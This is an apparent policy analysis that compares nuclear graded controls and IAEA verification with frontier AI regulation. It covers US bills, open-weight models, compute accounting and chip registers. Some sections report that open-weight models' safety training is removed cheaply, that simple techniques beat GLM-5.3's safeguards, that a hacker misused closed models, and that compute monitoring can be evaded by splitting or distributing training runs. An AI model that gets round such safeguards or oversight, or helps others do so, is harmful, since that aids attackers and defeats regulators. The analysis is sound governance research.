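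In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and twelve co-authors argue that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Federal drafts already borrow from SB 53. According to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the GAAIA draft has the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents but raises the maximum fine to $1 million a day.

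China is also developing grades for AI risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the country's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has an appendix on principles for grading these risks and another on managing the risks of AI agents. In the preface, the committee warns that models are beginning to show signs of recursive self-improvement. The framework is guidance rather than law, but the committee has revised it every year since 2024.

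### The US government's review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to ask companies for early access to advanced models. NOTUS's *AI EO Is A-Go* (2026) reports that agencies get 30 days to preview a model, after the White House scrapped a proposal for 90. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests. Eleven attempts at the UK's Zero Energy range would take about 20 days even if run one after another, at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours each. Thirty days is far too short to build a new test of that kind, which took the UK AI Security Institute five months.

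The review is officially voluntary, as Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described it that week, but it may not be in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

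By August the White House had a framework for evaluating models but had decided not to publish it. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, officials shared only high-level details with a few technology companies. Organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to demand the framework's criteria, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

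The government has some reason to keep particular tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but it has less reason to keep the overall scale secret. The IAEA's table of nuclear categories is public, including the exact quantities at which a duty begins, so a plant's owner can plan for the rules and critics such as Lyman can argue that a threshold is in the wrong place. A company facing the American review cannot easily plan for it, and the public cannot argue about where its thresholds should be.

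### Three bills in Congress

The American bills grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (GAAIA). The draft would have required large developers to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. These auditors would have checked whether a developer was following its own framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. CAISI could have revoked the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

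The draft would also have overridden state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls this one of the most contested questions in AI policy. Bullock called GAAIA the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so many state laws.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, joined others in introducing the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's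 own proposed bill uses similar figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Both thresholds are far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which involves thousands of victims.

Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's formal support, and lawmakers have introduced two stronger bills. Hashim and colleagues compare the three. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

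| Bill | Main sponsors | Control over release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Developer needs approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Model must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the companies |

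The SAFE AI Act goes furthest and is the only one of the bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so it would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to development, and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

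Those limits would slow a company down before it had a dangerous model, so they are more like the 2015 Iran deal's cap on centrifuges than an ordinary nuclear category.

The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, an ability that required 10²⁶ FLOP when the bill passed would require about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when those measures began.

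Maloy has also proposed the ATOMIC Act, which would direct the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI (Deseret News, *Can we keep AI from risking national security?*, 2026). The bill was introduced in the House on 27 July with one Democratic co-sponsor (AIP, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026*). The agency already has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's advice about nuclear weapons is correct, which companies' own testers mostly lack.

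None of these bills is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they want to act on the most serious dangers. Their bills would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### A proposal for federal hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document from November 2026, is the proposal closest to nuclear grading. Its slogan is "The more dangerous the AI, the stronger the safeguards". It begins by objecting that a few AI developers write their own hazard categories with almost no oversight, whereas each nuclear facility belongs to a category with its own required protections. It argues that without a common scale, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them,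 and courts have less basis for deciding who is liable.

In the first part of the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan for putting them into effect.

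Second, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while a model was still being built, checking that the protections matched its risk and kept it safe from theft and misuse. The idea comes from bank supervision, nuclear power plants and the Pentagon, which places staff in its contractors' factories. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

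The third part concerns military and intelligence AI. According to the document, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring in commercial AI quickly, without the safety reviews and independent tests that a new weapon has to pass. It adds that legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail. Under the plan, AI for high-risk missions would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before use. Contractors would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their tests and serious incidents. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented its system could face civil liability and penalties.

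The Department of Energy's hazard categories rank nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an uncontrolled release of radioactive material could spread, whether beyond the site, across it, or only close by. They address accidents, while the IAEA's three categories of physical protection, which use the 20 percent enrichment line, address theft. The accident categories have some appeal for AI because they are based on the harm that could occur if protections failed. But the department can use the quantity and type of radioactive material in a building to calculate how far the harm would spread, and nobody has a comparable calculation for loss of control of an AI model.

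The plan is most specific about checking, one of the five parts that a graded control needs. It sets out who would write the levels and which harms they would cover, but leaves the agencies to choose the measure and the thresholds. It doesn't specify how many levels there would be, how they would be revised, which customers could use a model at each level, or at what level the government could stop a release. The SAFE AI Act has a similar system of examiners and adds a power to block release, so the two would be fairly compatible.

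### Who should set the levels?

In a letter to Senate leaders in September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and for mandatory independent audits. The groups pointed to that summer's incidents with AI agents and to several whistleblowers, and said voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They also asked Congress to let states go beyond the federal minimum.

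The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes them on that last request. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles for AI law in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the role of federal testing. Cato's Londono (2026) replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws. He called a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

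Nuclear regulation partly supports him. A shared scale is more useful than fifty different ones, and the American Nuclear Society made a similar case against redrawing the uranium categories alone. But a single scale helps only if someone has worked out what belongs on it. The plan criticised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have CAISI develop the missing evaluation methods later, with the companies whose models they would measure. The institute expects that work to take years. If Congress overrode state laws first, there could be a period with no working rules at either level.

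The late-2026 bills avoid that gap by leaving stronger state laws in place, but this allows the patchwork that Londono dislikes. They do not solve the measurement problem, which also makes the hazard-level plan's six-month deadline look optimistic, at least for loss of control. The deadline is more realistic for hacking, where good tests already exist, and the agencies could publish levels for that risk first.

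## Can a permitted model be turned into a dangerous one?

A permitted model can be turned into a dangerous one if its weights are public, usually for very little money. A state whose uranium is just under the 20 percent line has already done most of the enrichment work, but it still needs centrifuges, which Iran spent two decades building and which inspectors can count. Someone who holds a model's weights needs no comparable plant. Premise 3, that reaching the dangerous end requires scarce inputs, is therefore true for the first developer to reach a capability but much less true for people who copy it.

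### What it costs to cross the line

A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in under two hours. The IAEA detects diversion by checking whether nuclear material has gone missing, which wouldn't reveal that a model had been copied because the owner would still have the weights.

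Changing a model is also cheap. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train a model further until it stops refusing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, and an AISI finding that removing safeguards can take minutes. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). By comparison, the 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example of training a 400-billion-parameter model would cost around $300 million at 2025 prices.

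| | Enriching a stock to weapons grade | Removing an open-weight model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Uranium containing at least 25 kg of uranium-235 | A free download |
| Equipment | Centrifuges, usually thousands | A few rented chips |
| Time | Under a week for Iran in 2025, with over 20,000 centrifuges | As little as a few minutes |
| What outsiders can see | Measurable changes at any inspected plant | Very little |

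These small sums pay only for unlocking abilities the model already has. Teaching it a dangerous skill it lacks costs more, though possibly still a small share of the original training cost. The limit on further training in MIRI's draft treaty is less than 0.3 percent of the compute in the 400-billion-parameter example.

An evaluator who tests an open-weight model with its safeguards on is therefore grading a version that users can discard the same day. The grade should depend on what the model can do without safeguards, with some allowance for what further training could add. Gomes points out that someone who removes the safeguards doesn't take on a provider's duties under the EU's guidelines, because those duties apply only to significant modifications and removing safeguards takes too little compute to count as one.

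### Are weights a finished weapon?

Sastry and colleagues see "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation" to the release of weights, because someone who reads a published bomb design still lacks the material. A Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, showed this in 1976 by designing a bomb on paper from public sources. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Phillips wanted to show that governments had to guard plutonium better, since almost any intelligent person could manage the design. Unlike a bomb design, published weights contain the result of the expensive step, which is training.

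How close that comes to a finished weapon depends on what else the user needs, and hacking requires little beyond the hardware to run the model. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 400-billion-parameter model needs at least ten of them just to hold its weights, unless someone compresses it. Few people own ten H100s, but many can afford to rent some for a few hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on the Firefox browser with about $1,000 of compute, and it succeeded against six recent releases.

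Attackers also need less skill than they used to. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave them vague instructions and carelessly edited his résumé on the server he launched the attacks from. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer.

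Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. Someone with perfect advice from a model on building one would still be where Phillips was, with a design and no plutonium. Biological weapons are in between, because their makers need materials, equipment and laboratory practice, but no enrichment plant. Sastry and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for hacking and weakest for nuclear weapons. The rules on publishing weights shouldn't necessarily be strictest for hacking, though, since a biological attack could kill far more people even if fewer people could carry one out.

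### Information that is secret from birth

American law restricts nuclear information as well as nuclear material. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Anyone who communicates such data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison, and the government can ask a court to stop them in advance.

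The main test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after a Wisconsin newspaper published similar material, and the magazine then ran the article.

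Zhang and Henderson think the doctrine may well apply to AI. A model that explained how to build a bomb could be communicating restricted data, even if it had pieced the explanation together from public sources. With a closed model, only the output might be secret, because the developer can filter it, but an open-weight model's weights might themselves be secret if users could extract the information from them. Developers' published warnings about weapons risks could also count against them as evidence that they had reason to expect harm.

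This would be a drastic rule, and the precedent for it is weak. The *Progressive* decision is not binding on other courts, and the case ended before an appeal court could decide whether the injunction was constitutional. The doctrine also covers only nuclear information, although a model's help is likely to matter more in hacking and biology. It has no grades either, since information is either restricted data or not. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises the question, and to test open-weight models before release because nobody can take the weights back. They also doubt whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct the secrets.

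The history of the bomb partly supports that doubt. When secrecy failed in 1979, nobody got a hydrogen bomb as a result, because the controls on nuclear material were still in place. If a model good at hacking gets out, there is no comparable second barrier.

### How long a lead lasts

Less than five months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced the model in mid-August, gave selected security partners access first, and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

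Anthropic then compared the two models. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 6 percent. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero on the same 100 tasks.

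Z.ai's two weeks of extra work did not achieve much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, had also assessed GLM-5.3 and ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking.

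Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. For general capability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. For hacking, AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, roughly matched a closed model from February on hacking and one from December 2025 overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for GLM-5.3.

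These estimates may be somewhat too short. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide. But AISI's tests probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, which would make its estimate too long.

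By any of these measures, the lag is less than a year. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026. If the lag stays between four and ten months, a model as good at hacking will become available for the public to download sometime between January and July 2027. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps, though GLM-5.3 has since come close to repeating one.

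### The falling price of using a capability

Once a capability exists, the price of using it also drops quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

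The price falls fastest when a capability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than 5-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Even at 5-fold, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $200 in a year and $40 in two. At 13-fold, it would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. These figures are only a rough guide, because nobody has shown that the price of hacking falls at the same rate as the price of answering science questions.

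These are all prices for running models that are already trained. The compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls more slowly, by roughly a factor of three each year, and that fall erodes compute thresholds. The price of running a model determines how many people can use a dangerous one once its weights are public. Some of those people will not need to rent chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

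### What the time is good for

Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may only affect when a capability spreads, who gets it and what it is used for. They propose using the delay to build defences with the more powerful AI that governments can still control.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best example so far. Defenders with early access through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. That is a real gain, but finding a flaw protects no one until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. The Firefox result suggests that attackers with open-weight models can exploit delays in that process, so some of the time gained would be well used to deliver updates faster.

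Five months is long enough to repair a lot of software, but probably not to replace old industrial equipment or develop a vaccine, so a five-month delay helps much less against some dangers than others. The 2015 Iran deal was meant to keep breakout time at a year or more for as long as its main limits applied, whereas a lead in AI disappears unless the developer keeps advancing.

A temporary control also needs a rule for ending it. Once a free model can do what a restricted one does, refusing customers the restricted model mostly inconveniences defenders. An AI model's grade should therefore be able to fall as well as rise even when the model itself hasn't changed, unlike uranium's. But then one developer that publishes its weights early can lower the grade for everybody. No American law on releasing weights would have bound Z.ai, which is Chinese.

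### The case for leaving weights open

Gomes argues that restricting open weights could make AI less safe. Most countries cannot train advanced models. Only 39 host a public cloud region, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs, so downloadable models are one of the few ways for the remaining countries to have AI that they control. If governments cut off that supply without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to smugglers, unapproved tools and providers beyond the reach of Western law. Regulators would then see less of how people use AI, and the danger might barely decrease.

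Gomes has some evidence for this displacement. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Gomes also notes that closed models are vulnerable to alteration whenever their developers let customers train them further, as the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment showed.

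A regulator cannot see what someone does with a downloaded model on a private computer, so forbidding the download takes away little oversight, which weakens the argument about visibility. Some oversight would be lost if users moved from monitored cloud services to hidden ones, but a rule covering only the most dangerous models would give few people a reason to move. Countries without their own AI industry could still download all other models. Closed models can be altered in the same way, but their developers can inspect what customers submit for training and close an account, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

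Restricting open weights would put their other benefits at risk. AISI, which is worried about the misuse of open weights, lists several benefits: users can keep their data private, a supplier cannot change or withdraw the model, and some safety research is impossible without access to weights. Fasano and colleagues concede that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too. These benefits are a good reason to set a high threshold for restricting weights, but they don't show that weights should never be restricted.

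Gomes would put the controls in hardware instead of restricting weights, using chips that can prove what they are running and limits on unverified computing. An international body similar to the IAEA would oversee the system. In principle, this would cover a model even after release. But Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use lack these features, and the small models that run on home computers would be the hardest to cover.

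Two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to focus on strengthening their defences. The hacker in his example triggered only ten policy warnings in more than 1,000 sessions with closed models, so those models' safeguards had not stopped him either. Uren is probably right that no restriction on hacking ability will last. But defenders used the months before GLM-5.3 to find thousands of flaws, and they would have had less time if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April.

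## Who could check what level a model is at?

A rule that holds back dangerous models before release can work only if someone other than the developer knows how dangerous each model is. Inspectors could already count a developer's chips and estimate how much computing those chips have done. Checking a model's abilities is harder because inspectors would have to run the model, and no international body has the right to do that. Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice with the first kind of check, which begins with bookkeeping.

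### How inspectors balance the books

A plant that handles nuclear material keeps accounts of it, and its government passes them to the IAEA. At the end of each period, the operator measures everything on site and calculates how much is missing:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 370 kg at the end. It should have 400 kg, so 30 kg is missing, which is nearly four significant quantities. Someone may have stolen the plutonium, but it could also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements could be slightly wrong.

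Measurement error alone could easily explain the gap. If a plant handles 8 tonnes a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If that 80 kg is one standard deviation, an inspector who wanted a false alarm no more than one year in twenty would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when nothing had been stolen.

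Balancing the material accounts every month helps, because the uncertainty for a month's throughput is under 7 kg. But a thief who took 700 g a month would still have enough for a bomb within a year.

The IAEA therefore adds other checks, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes in detail. Inspectors put seals on containers they have measured and install cameras to watch them. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the footage shows that nobody touched the container, the old measurement still holds. Inspectors also compare the building with its declared floor plan to check for hidden rooms. They measure many containers quickly to detect large thefts from a few of them, and measure a random sample precisely to detect small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a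 diversion.

This verification is fairly cheap. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, counts about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Baker puts the 2022 budget for the work at about $150 million. Baker knows of no state that has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the treaty's full safeguards, although Iraq planned to. The system failed at secret sites, which it was not originally designed to find.

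### The same calculation for computing

The equivalent for AI is a multiplication:

Training compute = number of chips × speed × share of capacity used × time

An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that, 10,000 of these chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would need about 289 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
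|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are whole objects with serial numbers, so a count of chips received, shipped, scrapped and still on site should balance exactly. It is harder to know how much of their capacity the operator used, and for what.

At 40 percent utilisation, a data centre with 100,000 chips does about 1.3 × 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) a year. A secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 8 percent of that, so an inspector who knew the site's total usage to within 10 percent could miss it. A run at the EU's threshold would use 0.8 percent, so even an error of 1 percent could hide it. Inspectors have the same problem at the plutonium plant, where a small dangerous quantity can be hidden in a large legitimate flow.

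Computation is also harder to check afterwards. If inspectors doubt a measurement of plutonium, they can measure the same container again. Once a chip has finished a calculation, only the records and the output remain, and the operator controls both. Inspectors would have to monitor chips while they ran, or make operators keep records that are hard to fake.

### What an inspector could see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full power, before cooling, and infrared images can show the heat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power monitoring as ready to use for finding such sites. But power readings cannot show whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm.

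Combining several signals works better than relying on one. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity, and it was right 95 percent of the time. However, the operators in that test were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested such software on operators who are.

Splitting up a training run makes it less visible. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Ansari cites an analysis which found that its developers could in theory have presented the run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. Cloud companies that did not share records would each see only small jobs. Some start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The computers that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only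 once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and it isn't clear whether models trained this way can catch up.

A secret AI site would also leave less evidence than a secret nuclear one. Centrifuges shed uranium particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Inspectors found such particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. If an operator moved the chips out before an inspection, the inspector might find racks and cooling equipment but no trace of the model.

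Even a perfect count of operations would not show what they were for. The same chips could train a model to predict the weather or to break into networks. A developer could train a very large model in private, use its answers to train a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. The compute figure for the released model might be accurate and below the threshold, yet be a poor measure of what the model had learned.

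Regulators mostly lack even an independent count of compute. Ansari finds that the EU and the US based their compute rules on figures that developers report, while Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. None of the three has built a technical way to check what developers report.

### An agency for AI and a register of chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes building an International AI Agency in five stages. National AI institutes would first test leading models and then pool their methods. Governments would next agree on common standards at international summits. The agency would then check whether companies followed those standards, at first by comparing published documents. It would try out audits and inspections of data centres only in the last stage.

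Belfield's second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to accept this. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows nuclear exports only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield thinks the threat of being cut off would keep working after a country had bought its first chips, because chips become outdated too quickly for a stockpile to stay useful for long.

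The plan relies on only a few companies making the key products. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, far fewer than make dual-use nuclear goods. Belfield estimates that a basic register of advanced chips would need reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The register could leave out almost all other electronics, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is of this type.

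Belfield wrote this in September 2024, and the first stages look less certain now. He expected the network of national AI institutes to grow into the agency, but Rost reports that the United States has since withdrawn from joint testing. Belfield also thought the agency would more likely begin with American allies and leave out China, in which case its standards would not bind Z.ai or other Chinese companies. The Secure Chips Agreement could still make it harder for them to get chips, which a summit declaration could not do.

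*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) has the narrower aim of keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. It proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to compare the chips with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, someone would verify its disposal to prevent a secret resale.

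This is close to nuclear material accounting, and most of it uses methods that export officials already know. The weak point is undeclared sites. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That is probably true of the largest, but a site with 10,000 chips uses no more electricity than many factories. Baker concludes that the IAEA learns of secret nuclear sites mainly from national intelligence agencies, which choose what to share. An AI agency would probably depend on them too.

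### Which checks are ready

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI computing. Some get different ratings for different versions. The table gives a selection.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; power monitoring; inspections of data centres; export controls |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers; a chip register; software that checks a chip's location |
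| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters on chips; proof of how a developer trained a model; remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only if several governments approve |

A national regulator could make extensive use of the first two rows, because it can order cloud companies within its borders to hand over records and identify their customers. Rivals in a treaty would rely more on the last two rows, because neither would trust records that the other could edit.

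Location checks are among the more practical ideas. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 150 km away. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may just be busy, but an owner whose chip never answered quickly enough would have to explain why. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

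Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. If M of a country's N declared chips break the rules, the number an inspector must check at random to have a probability p of finding at least one is approximately

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

If 10,000 out of a million chips are in violation, an inspector who checks 230 chips at random has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If only 1,000 are in violation, the inspector has to check about 2,300 for the same chance. Baker uses this method to estimate that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less, though the estimate is very rough. The method also assumes that the inspector can recognise a violation on sight. An inspector can see that a chip is missing, but can't see whether a chip was used in a secret training run last month.

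Proof of training is meant to solve that problem. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and record a digital fingerprint of each. An inspector could then pick a stretch of training at random, rerun it from one copy to the next, and check whether the result matches. According to Ansari, current versions are not provably secure, and nobody has a system that could handle the largest training runs at a reasonable cost.

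Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, and puts the total at six to eight years or more. Work that began in April 2026, when the review appeared, would finish in about 2032 at the earliest. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that is roughly when chip-making becomes too widespread for a few governments to impose these mechanisms.

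Better algorithms make the delay more serious. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.4 × 10²³ in six years. Sixteen of the chips in the earlier example could do that much computation in about eight months. By the time the new counters work in large data centres, much of the danger might come from sites too small to inspect.

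### How long the nuclear system took

The IAEA's safeguards system took around forty years to reach something like its present form. The agency was founded in 1957, and its first safeguards covered little more than research reactors. During the 1960s it extended them to other declared sites. Its model agreement for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed around 1970. The agency began looking seriously for undeclared sites only in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

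Baker argues that this gradual approach was necessary. Governments at first saw unannounced inspections as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty, and they accepted stronger checks after living with weaker ones. Improvements that the agency's members could adopt by majority vote came quickly, while those that each country had to ratify took years longer, and some countries still haven't ratified them. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for checking AI whose powers are easy to extend.

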